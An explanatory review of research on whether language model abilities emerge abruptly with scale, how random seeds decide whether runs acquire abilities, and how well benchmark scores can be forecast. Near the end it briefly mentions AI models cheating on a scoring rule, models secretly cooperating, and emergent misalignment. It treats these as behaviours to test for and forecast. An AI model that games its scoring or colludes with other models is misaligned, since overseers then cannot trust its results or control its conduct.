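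The re-scoring of LaMDA used smooth Brier curves as evidence against sudden jumps. That evidence is weaker because part of the smooth improvement could have come from larger models giving less extreme probabilities, which Wei and colleagues had noticed on three multiple-choice tasks. On the same tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options separated only at a certain model size, when accuracy rose.

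### A threshold of loss instead of size

Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This also explains why earlier graphs showed thresholds of size. If every model trains on the same amount of text, the scaling law for loss reduces to

loss = e + (N₀/N)^α

Here e also includes the loss due to the limited text, and N₀ is a fitted constant. If an ability requires the loss to fall below some value η, the model needs more than

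N = N₀ × (η − e)^(−1/α)

parameters. Change the amount or quality of the text, and the critical size changes too. Wei and colleagues had found 14 tasks on which PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggested better training data as one possible reason. A fixed critical size for each ability could not account for this.

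The value 2.2 can't be applied directly to differently trained models because, as Du and colleagues point out, the loss depends on the training text and how it is divided into tokens. The agreement between the four benchmarks is also less remarkable than it looks, since one set of word problems is a translation of the other and both exams use multiple choice. Du and colleagues tried continuous scores only on the exams, so the bend in the word-problem results could still be partly due to counting only correct final answers.

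A loss threshold doesn't explain the abilities either, because it marks when scores start to rise but doesn't show what the model has learned by then. The model may have learned to make better use of examples in the prompt. Krakauer and colleagues cite the argument that many supposedly emergent abilities come from a predictable improvement in this skill, together with later training to follow instructions. Results from the largest GPT-3 model give this argument some support. It solved 34.2 percent of three-digit additions without examples and 80.4 percent with them. If many benchmarks depend on one general skill, their scores might start to rise together without a separate sudden event for each. But Du and colleagues also gave examples in a reading test on which scores improved from the start, so the format of the prompt cannot be the only cause. They think the difficulty of the questions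 made the difference.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in miniature models and compares them with those in GPT-3, which would mean that abrupt change doesn't require a large model. In October 2026 van Duijn and colleagues described the question of whether abilities appear suddenly as still contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that anyone claiming a jump first use a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, test without examples, and look inside the model for progress that precedes the visible rise. Few of the jumps from 2022 have passed all of these checks, and the last one requires research on how abilities form during training.

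### What is left of the first step

Many benchmark scores rise smoothly as models grow, and much of the sharpness of many reported jumps comes from the scoring. The first step of the argument against understanding, that abilities appear suddenly, is therefore false as a general claim. But there is good evidence that on some tasks, models stay at chance over a wide range of sizes and then start to improve. On at least the two exams that Du and colleagues re-scored, this pattern remains under continuous scores.

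A bend of this kind supports the argument less than a leap from nothing to mastery would. Researchers who train and test models at closely spaced sizes, or save copies during training, can see the improvement begin while scores are still low. Where it begins can still surprise them, and that is enough for the argument to continue. Most of these graphs also show only one trained model at each size, so a bend could partly reflect a lucky or unlucky training run.

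## What chance in training changes

The second step of the argument is that chance in training determines which abilities a model has. Several groups have tested this by repeating the same training run many times and changing only the random choices. They used image classifiers, language models of up to 7 billion parameters, and hundreds of tiny networks that learn to add. They found that chance makes very little difference to most average scores but can determine whether a model has a particular ability.

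### How small a difference is enough

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. They varied one source of chance at a time, with 100 runs for each: the starting parameters, the order of the photographs, the random cropping and flipping of photographs, or the rounding differences in the chips. Every source had about the same effect. Accuracy was about 90 percent, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about a quarter of a percentage point. Any two finished networks gave different answers for 10 to 11 percent of the test photographs.

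Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would have this effect. They picked one parameter in the first layer and changed it by the smallest amount the computer could store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the photographs and the rounding. In one pair of runs, the two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the training photographs, 2.33 points after two and 10.42 points after three. The gap then closed, and the networks finished at 90.0 and 90.12 percent. Over 100 runs with a different tiny change each time, two finished networks disagreed on 10.6 percent of the photographs, about as often as networks with completely different starting parameters. A small language model behaved the same way.

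Havlík cites this result, which depends on the network being non-linear. In a purely linear network, the tiny change altered no test answers, but adding one layer between input and output made training unstable. Almost any random influence changes some parameter by at least as much as this tiny change, so it can produce the full variation. Removing the rounding differences slowed training by about 15 percent in this case.

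Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, investigated when during training a small change matters. They trained an image network up to a chosen moment, made two copies, changed one of them slightly, and trained both to the end under identical conditions. To compare the results, they blended the two sets of parameters, θ and θ′, in different proportions α and measured

loss(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − [α loss(θ) + (1 − α) loss(θ′)]

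The largest value of this difference is the "barrier" between the two networks. If the barrier is close to zero, the two runs found essentially the same solution, and blends of the networks work about as well as the networks themselves. If it is high, the runs found different solutions, and some blends work much worse.

Changing a single parameter at the start of training reliably produced a high barrier. Changes of the same size had much less effect after 0.5 percent of training. Halfway through training, only a very large change, about a tenth of the scale of the starting parameters, produced a barrier.

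This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first tenth of training, let chance act at every step after that, and still got almost the full variation in accuracy. Kwok and colleagues made only one change and kept everything else fixed, and a network can become robust to a single small disturbance but still drift when disturbed at every step. The two teams also measured different things. Summers and Dinneen measured accuracy, while Kwok and colleagues measured the barrier between networks, and networks with a high barrier between them can be equally accurate.

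These experiments only partly support Havlík's comparison with the weather. In a standard chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in both the distance between the two sets of parameters and the barrier, but did not find it. Unlike the weather, training is extremely sensitive at the beginning but soon becomes much less so.

### What hardly varies between runs

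Two runs can take different paths and still produce equally good models. Summers and Dinneen trained a small language model 100 times and got a loss of about 4.32, with a standard deviation between runs of less than 0.003. This is why the scaling law for loss can make accurate predictions without including the seed.

Average benchmark scores are also quite stable. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten language models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The models received the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting parameters. Some of the results at the end of training were:

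| Benchmark | Number of questions | Average score (percent) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 70.08 | 0.12 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 1,838 | 76.93 | 0.39 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.89 | 1.75 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.80 | 2.04 |

The larger variation at the bottom of the table comes partly from the tests. COPA has only 100 questions, so one lucky answer adds a whole point. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports similar stability across three seeds at 3 billion parameters, with average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Scores on a grammar benchmark varied more, by up to 1.6 points.

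van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined both the starting parameters and the order of the text. Of the 50 runs, only two had clearly unusual scores. Both were at the largest size, and in both the loss had suddenly shot up during training. Statistics of the parameters showed that these runs had left the usual course long before their scores fell.

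The averages hide a good deal of disagreement, however. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared the models' answers question by question, using a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. It was about 0.5 between models trained with different seeds. If two models each spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree on 25 percent of questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 would mean they agree on only 62.5 percent. Two models with the same score can therefore get quite different questions right.

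Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found something similar when they compared the probabilities that these models gave to the next token. Early in training, the models mostly learn how common each word is, and their predictions become more alike. Then they start to use the context, and their predictions move sharply apart, even though the loss keeps falling in every run, which means each model is still getting closer to the patterns of real text. The larger models slowly come together again, but the smallest hardly do and finish about as far apart as they began. Predictions for rare words vary the most between seeds.

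### What can vary a great deal

Differences of this kind matter most when a model is given input unlike its training data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on a test that resembled the training examples. They then tested whether the copies had learned about sentence structure. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. Accuracy on examples of this type ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

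Nobody could have guessed this from the ordinary test, because a model can do well on it either by relying on shared words or by paying attention to who did what to whom. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a milder case. Researchers trained models to follow instructions with three seeds, then tested them for human-like errors of judgement. Some of these biases hardly changed, but others were almost absent with one seed and strong with another.

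An experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows how such differences can arise. The researchers trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary verb of the main clause. Only the second rule is correct English, but every question example in the training data fit both. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary produces nonsense.

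Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models for each setup and tested them on sentences of this harder type. Models with three layers scored around 70 percent, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100 percent and some scored 0, so the larger models did apply a rule consistently, but which rule they learned depended on the seed. Models were more likely to learn the correct rule when more of the other sentences in the training data favoured it, but some learned the wrong rule even when all of those sentences favoured the correct one.

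### Hundreds of networks that learn to add

In the main experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers with 40. A network that has learned a general procedure should be able to handle the extra digits, while one that has learned something that works only at familiar lengths will fail. To make a general procedure easier to learn, the researchers had the networks write their answers backwards, starting with the units, and added markers to the text to help them match up the digits.

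Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks at each size, all with the same recipe but different seeds. Some networks had six layers and one to twelve attention heads per layer. (An attention head is a component that determines which earlier tokens the network draws information from.) The others had eight heads per layer and one to twelve layers.

At the smallest sizes, every network failed. At many of the larger sizes, the results were bimodal, with one cluster of failed runs and another of successful runs. As the networks grew, more runs landed in the successful cluster. The most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size, but the share of runs scoring at least 20 percent rose gradually around that size, and so did the average score of those runs.

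All of these scores count a sum as right only if every digit is right, so the scoring might have created the clusters. To check this, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous error score. For each sum, they took the loss on the token that the network predicted worst, and then averaged over all the sums:

error = average over sums of max(−ln p)

Here p is the probability the network gave to a correct token, and the maximum is over the tokens of one sum. The score has no threshold, so a slight improvement in the network changes it only slightly. An average over all tokens would have hidden most failures, because one badly predicted digit among 40 barely changes the average but makes the whole answer wrong. The two clusters remained under the continuous score.

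The clusters also appeared abruptly. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers in networks with eight heads per layer, and at two heads per layer in networks with six layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret these as the minimum sizes that the ability requires. Most runs did not succeed until the networks were larger still, so someone who trained a single network at each size would probably overestimate the minimum.

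They also found a minimum number of layers for a counting task, in which networks trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers had to continue to 60. One-layer networks were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on but never managed to continue to 60, however wide they were. The random seed therefore made no difference to whether they succeeded.

The counting task also shows that a larger network is not always more likely to succeed. As Zhao and colleagues made four-layer networks wider, the average score over 250 seeds fell and then rose. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the scores of successful runs kept improving with width.

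### What one run at each size can show

A simple example makes it easier to see how gradual change can look sudden. Suppose that a failed run always scores 0 and a successful one always scores 80, and that the chance of success, p, rises from 30 to 45 to 60 percent over three model sizes. The mean score is then

mean = p × 80 + (1 − p) × 0

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (percent) | 30 | 45 | 60 |
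| Mean score | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| Most common score | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The mean score rises by 12 points each time, but no single run scores 24, 36 or 48. The most common score stays at 0 until the chance of success passes 50 percent, then jumps to 80. It jumps only because successes begin to outnumber failures.

If a developer trains one model at each size and plots the three scores, there are eight possible graphs. The most likely is 0, 0, 80, which has a probability of 0.70 × 0.55 × 0.60, or about 23 percent, and looks like a typical emergent ability. In the graph 0, 80, 80, which has a probability of about 19 percent, the jump comes one size earlier. In about 35 percent of cases, the score falls at some point as size increases, as in 80, 0, 80, and the developer might conclude that larger models can get worse. In the remaining cases, about 23 percent, the graph is flat at 0 or 80. Several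 developers could therefore use the same recipe, report their results honestly, and disagree about whether the ability emerges suddenly and at what size.

Zhao and colleagues found such contradictions in their counting results. As model size increased, the score jumped for one seed and rose almost in a straight line for another. Networks of different sizes need different numbers of starting parameters, so using the same seed doesn't make their runs comparable, and each point is in effect a separate draw. The plain-language summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* therefore warns against judging what models of a given size can do from a single model.

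This does not mean that all the jumps in published graphs are luck, because some of them might have appeared with every seed.

### Evidence from larger language models

Training hundreds of large models from scratch would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with two versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output head, which turns the network's activity into probabilities for tokens, with random numbers. Then they continued training the whole model on mixtures of news text and practice questions for the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They report 80 such models for each mixture, though an appendix gives 20 for the larger version.

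When practice questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to 0. They scored well below the 25 percent that guessing would give because they did not produce valid multiple-choice answers. At 10 percent, the models split into two clusters, one near 0 and the other at 25 percent or above. Above 20 percent, all 80 models did about as well as guessing or better. Increasing model size had a similar effect. With 10 percent practice questions, the larger version consistently reached the upper cluster.

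The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, and Zhao and colleagues checked them with Hartigan's dip test. The test measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the closest distribution with only one peak. For the smaller models trained with 10 percent practice questions, a gap as large as the one observed would occur less than once in a thousand times if there were only one peak. The training loss of 80 models, by contrast, formed a single smooth peak. Ordinary variation in training therefore does not always produce two clusters, and a developer who watched only the training loss would not have noticed the clusters on MMLU.

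The experiment's main weakness is that only the last attention layer and the output head started from random numbers. All the other parameters came from a single trained model that could already answer MMLU questions. So the experiment shows that chance can decide whether a damaged model recovers an ability, which is not quite the same as whether a new model acquires it. Fully independent runs might vary more, because all their layers would differ, or less, because they would have far more text to learn from. The ability that separated the clusters was also modest. The successful models had learned to answer in the right format, but many were little more accurate than random guessing.

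Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, avoided the first problem by using independently trained models, the same family that van der Wal and colleagues had studied. In one task, the model reads a string of numbers and then the same string again without its last number, which it has to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, depending on the seed. At 160 million and 410 million parameters all ten seeds learned it, but at different points in training. The probability of the right number rose abruptly, so the jump did not come from an all-or-nothing score. (Baherwani and colleagues trace it to changes in the models' attention heads.)

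Baherwani and colleagues' evidence has a different limit, since each task consisted of a single prompt. They chose this design because a model learns to answer different prompts of the same type at different times, so averaging over prompts would blur the jump. All their models were also small, with fewer than a billion parameters. The ten models with 7 billion parameters can't show whether larger models behave the same way, because all of them were still close to guessing on MMLU when training ended. Madaan and colleagues did see a sudden jump in a model with 13 billion parameters, after about 800 billion tokens. But they trained only one such model, so we don't know whether models trained with other seeds would have jumped at the same point.

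Some abilities appear on a much more regular schedule. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) concerns attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. The number of training steps before they form, U, follows the formula

U = e^α × B^β × C^γ

where B is the amount of text in each batch, C is the length of text that the model can read at once, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. In runs with three seeds, the average values of β and γ were −0.470 and −0.589, so doubling the batch cuts the number of steps by about 28 percent and doubling the length cuts it by about 34 percent. These two design choices accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in timing, which leaves very little for the seed to explain.

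### Unpredictable runs and predictable odds

The second step of the argument is therefore true of some abilities at some sizes. In the addition experiment, networks that were too small failed with every seed. In the Qwen2.5 and repetition experiments, every seed worked once the model was large enough. Chance decided the outcome at sizes in between, where the same recipe produced both successes and failures. This range doesn't always end at a convenient size, since even the best-trained question-forming models sometimes learned the wrong rule.

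Within that range, nobody could have predicted whether a particular run would succeed without doing most of it. But the proportion of successful runs usually changed gradually and regularly as the models grew or the training data improved. An unpredictable outcome can still have a probability that follows a law, and researchers can estimate that probability by counting successes across many runs. A single run shows only that its outcome is possible. If the true chance of success is 45 percent, an estimate from ten runs will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, and an estimate from 200 runs by about 3.5.

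Developers can also improve their odds by repeating the training and keeping a model that has the ability. If each run has a 30 percent chance of success, nine independent runs have a 96 percent chance of producing at least one such model. This is cheap with small networks, but even a second run would be extremely expensive with the largest language models, so developers who want to know the odds have to estimate them from smaller models.

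## Forecasting abilities before a model is trained

The third step of the argument is that nobody can forecast a model's abilities before training it. How true this is depends on what is being forecast. Developers can forecast a new model's loss accurately. Forecasts of its average ability across many benchmarks hold up until training methods change. Forecasts of its score on a single named task used to fail more often than they succeeded, but they improved a great deal in 2026. None of the methods described here can forecast behaviour that nobody has thought to test, because they all need a test to start from.

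### Loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast of a large model's loss. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same methods, none of them with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted the curve

loss = a × C^b + c

Here C is the amount of computation, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve. OpenAI measured the loss on its own program code, which the training text did not include.

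Other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable when they fitted them to small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) traced much of this unreliability to poor tuning. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. The smallest models were very sensitive to the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the step size. When the researchers tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size and kept the best, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

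Forecasting far ahead remains risky even with good tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several separate samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales. Far from the data, a forecast depends mostly on the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, and small models' losses are too far above that level to show where it is.

### Average ability

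Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a new record when they came out. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.) The record had risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024. This kind of forecast uses only the date, so it estimates how good the best model in the world will be on that date, not what a particular training run will produce.

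Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, was a good test of the line. The line's prediction for that day was about 168, with a 90 percent prediction interval from about 164 to 174. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 174, and the previous record was 169. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the line and at the edge of the interval. Epoch's estimates for the same model shift slightly as new results come in, so it hardly matters whether the score was just inside or just outside. At the end of August the best score had been two and a half points below the line, so someone who looked only at the summer of 2026 might have concluded that progress was slowing.

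A change in training methods can cause much larger errors. Before reasoning models, the record rose by only about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162. The change is hard to date even in hindsight. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put the acceleration in April 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, and noted that progress on a separate measure, the length of tasks models can complete, sped up in October 2024. Epoch AI later examined four measures of capability and found a break in the trend for the index and for some of the others.

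The index is also only a rough guide to how well models do particular kinds of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own research. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index. But when Epoch graded their work by hand against the standard it expects of employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the standard. An accurate forecast of the index would not have predicted the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

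### The score on one task

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write short programs, using the HumanEval benchmark. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. In the smaller models, OpenAI found that

−(average of ln(pass rate)) ≈ α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants and the average is over problems. Suppose a small model solves a problem on 10 percent of its attempts, so that −ln(0.1) is 2.3. If this number shrinks by 30 percent with every tenfold increase in computation, three such increases bring it down to 0.79, which is a pass rate of 45 percent.

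Before GPT-4's training finished, OpenAI recorded predictions of its performance based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and those for four other groups were almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The accurate forecasts are strong evidence because OpenAI could not adjust them after seeing the results. But the formula works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because it uses the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined at zero. It can't forecast abilities that small models lack completely, which are the ones people usually call emergent.

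OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task on which performance was hard to forecast. In this task, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. For example, paying 100 dollars for a 1 percent chance of winning 500 dollars is a bad bet even if it wins. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that the prompt first shows the model solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so the model can easily learn to judge by the result. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast that extended the earlier results would have been wrong even about the direction of change.

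Multiple-choice tests are difficult to forecast for a more general reason. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve such benchmarks and followed the calculation from the model's probabilities to its mark on each question:

1. The calculation starts with ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write next.
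2. Taking the exponential gives p itself.
3. Dividing p by the total probability of the options listed in the question gives the correct answer's share.
4. The model gets a mark if the correct answer has the largest share.

They then measured how closely each quantity correlated with training computation. On a benchmark of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 on about 90 percent of the questions for ln p, about 40 percent for the correct answer's share, and fewer still for the final mark.

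Most of the predictability is lost at the third step because that step brings in the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a question has two options. A small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.06. The probability of the right answer has doubled, but its share of the two options' combined probability has fallen from 67 to 40 percent, and accuracy on the question has dropped from 1 to 0. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too, which Schaeffer and colleagues think may be possible. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did not solve the problem.

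In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed an earlier study's results on 46 tasks to see how often a simple forecast from loss could work. After a standard transformation of the loss, the score followed a straight line on 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, the score fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

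Some of these irregularities depended on how researchers had set up the test. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models were too similar in loss, but a trend appeared in the study with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to current practice. They point out that neural networks were notoriously hard to train until researchers learned how.

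### Giving small models part of the solution

On a hard benchmark, small models score close to zero and there is no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, published in November, got around this by making the benchmark easier by degrees. They call the amount of help the hint level, H. At H = 0 the model takes the original test. They provided help in three ways:

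- **Truncation:** the model sees the first part of a worked solution, reworded so that it doesn't give away the final answer. H is the fraction shown.
- **Masking:** the model sees the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden. H is the fraction left visible.
- **Logit mixing:** a stronger model, the teacher, helps to choose each token. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. The researchers multiply the teacher's logits by H and add them to those of the model they are testing.

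Scores rose smoothly with H, even for models that had scored almost nothing without help. More help also had much the same effect as more computation. The researchers could therefore fit one S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to both:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁s + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here s is the base-10 logarithm of the training computation. F is a floor for models too weak to show any improvement, and B and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve. β₁ and β₂ set how much computation and hints help, and β₃ shifts the whole curve. The researchers fitted these six numbers to small models at every hint level, then set H to 0 to get the forecast for a large model.

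An invented example shows why this works. Let F and B be 0, A be 1, and the sum inside σ be 2s + 4H − 46. The scores, in percent, are then as follows, with computation in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations):

| Computation | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.2 | 1.8 | 12 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 | 12 | 50 |
| 10²² | 12 | 50 | 88 |
| 10²³ | 50 | 88 | 98 |

A forecaster with only the two smallest models would see scores of 0.2 and 1.8 percent without hints, which are hard to tell apart from noise. With hints, the same models score up to 50 percent. The forecaster can use these higher scores to work out that half a unit of H is equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation, and then predict how the scores without hints will continue.

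The main test used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and Delphi, a series of openly available models that differ in size but share one training recipe. Without hints, every Delphi model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5 and 2 percent. Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing to fit their curve to models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, then forecast the score of the model trained with 10²³, a thousand times as much. Their forecast was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9 percent. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and the forecast was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs.

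They also tried the method on families of finished models from Alibaba and Google, using AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Across all the families and benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the ordinary curve was fitted to only two small models and predicted a score of almost 100 percent for a model that scored 12. The forecast with hints, which averages one forecast from truncation and one from masking, was off by 3 points. Overall, it was more accurate than the ordinary forecast in 17 of 19 comparisons.

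The method is less reliable than the best figures suggest. When the large model had more than ten times the computation of the small ones, masking alone gave forecasts well below the true score, and truncation alone gave forecasts well above it. Averaging the two helped because their errors partly cancelled. Logit mixing needs a suitable teacher, and its forecasts for the finished models were poor when the teacher came from the same family. The main comparisons also leave out cases in which even the largest model scored zero, so they don't show how often the method would predict an ability that then fails to appear. Van Adrichem and colleagues made their forecasts when the large models already existed, whereas OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-4 in advance.

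### Other methods from 2026

Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs to predict a language model's later scores from its early scores and its probabilities for individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for ordinary S-shaped curves, even though the curves were given the true future loss. On models with a different design and different training text, the curves' errors were about four times as large as on familiar models. The network did much better on these unfamiliar models, but it needs the scores from the first 20 percent of a run, so it can't make forecasts before training starts.

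Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for signs of progress in models that can't yet solve a task. They gave a model an expert's written solution and checked, token by token, how well it would have predicted the expert's next step. A model that can't find a solution by itself may still recognise the important steps when it sees them. From these checks they calculated 80 measures and chose, for each benchmark, the one that had followed the smoothest path so far. They then used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to forecast its scores after 1.4 million steps. Some of the errors, in percentage points, were:

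| Benchmark | Forecast from expert solutions | Forecast from loss | Forecast from computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten benchmarks | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The new method halved the average error but was the best of the three on only five of the ten benchmarks, and nobody could have known beforehand which five. Patel and colleagues found no single measure that worked in every case. They made forecasts for only one model and did not try to forecast scores on hard reasoning tasks or tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

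Developers with a fixed budget may care less about one model's exact score than about what a good team could achieve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from thousands of models to estimate the score that 98 percent of models stay below at each amount of computation. With 10²⁴ FLOPs, for example, this limit is about 83 percent on a test of following instructions and 54 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems. To test whether the limits hold over time, they estimated them from one period's models and checked them against the next period's. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent.

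On the mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding the old limit, particularly in the earliest comparison. Zhang and colleagues accept that a new type of training recipe could raise any of the limits in the same way. They also compared only amounts of computation found in both periods. Their test therefore shows that a limit can hold for several months, but it does not show that the limit applies to models larger than any before.

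### Behaviour nobody thought to test

All these methods require somebody to have chosen a test. Hints and expert solutions also require problems with worked answers, which van Adrichem and colleagues expect to become harder to write as models improve. They suggest that hints might one day help developers control behaviour such as cheating on a scoring rule or secret cooperation between models, but they tested neither.

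A developer cannot work out what a model will do from a forecast of its loss. Du and colleagues had seen a link between loss and benchmark scores in models of different sizes. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues found on several easy benchmarks that this link also holds between two different designs trained on the same text. A developer can conclude from this that two models with the same loss will probably behave alike. But nobody could have predicted from a loss curve, for example, that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

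Once people have noticed a behaviour, they can write a test for it and look for early signs in smaller models. The methods above may then work on it. Similarly, a drug trial can estimate how often a known side effect occurs, but it can easily miss one that nobody is looking for. Even if every score followed a perfectly predictable curve, it would still be difficult to think of the right behaviours to test for.

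### Missing signal, missing data or a limit in principle

Many forecasts failed because abilities were measured poorly. A model that is close to solving a problem and one that is nowhere near it can both score zero. Hints and expert solutions reveal the difference, and forecasts from the same small models then become much more accurate. The small models already held the information needed for these forecasts, so the earlier failures are not evidence that the abilities are unpredictable.

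Other failures came from having too few training runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra Delphi models so that most compute levels had three seeds. Their average error with logit mixing was then 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 when they used only the original models, which mostly had one seed each. The trend on BoolQ and the scaling laws in badly tuned small models, which had seemed to be missing, also appeared when researchers collected more data. Collecting more data is practical because small runs take little compute. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. But few available model series vary only in scale, and van Adrichem and colleagues could not tell how much of their remaining error came from this.

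More small experiments would not solve every forecasting problem. When the random seed determines whether a training run succeeds, even a perfect forecast could give only the probability of success. Forecasts also depend on developers continuing to use similar methods. For example, experiments with 2023 methods could not have measured what reasoning models would add a year later.

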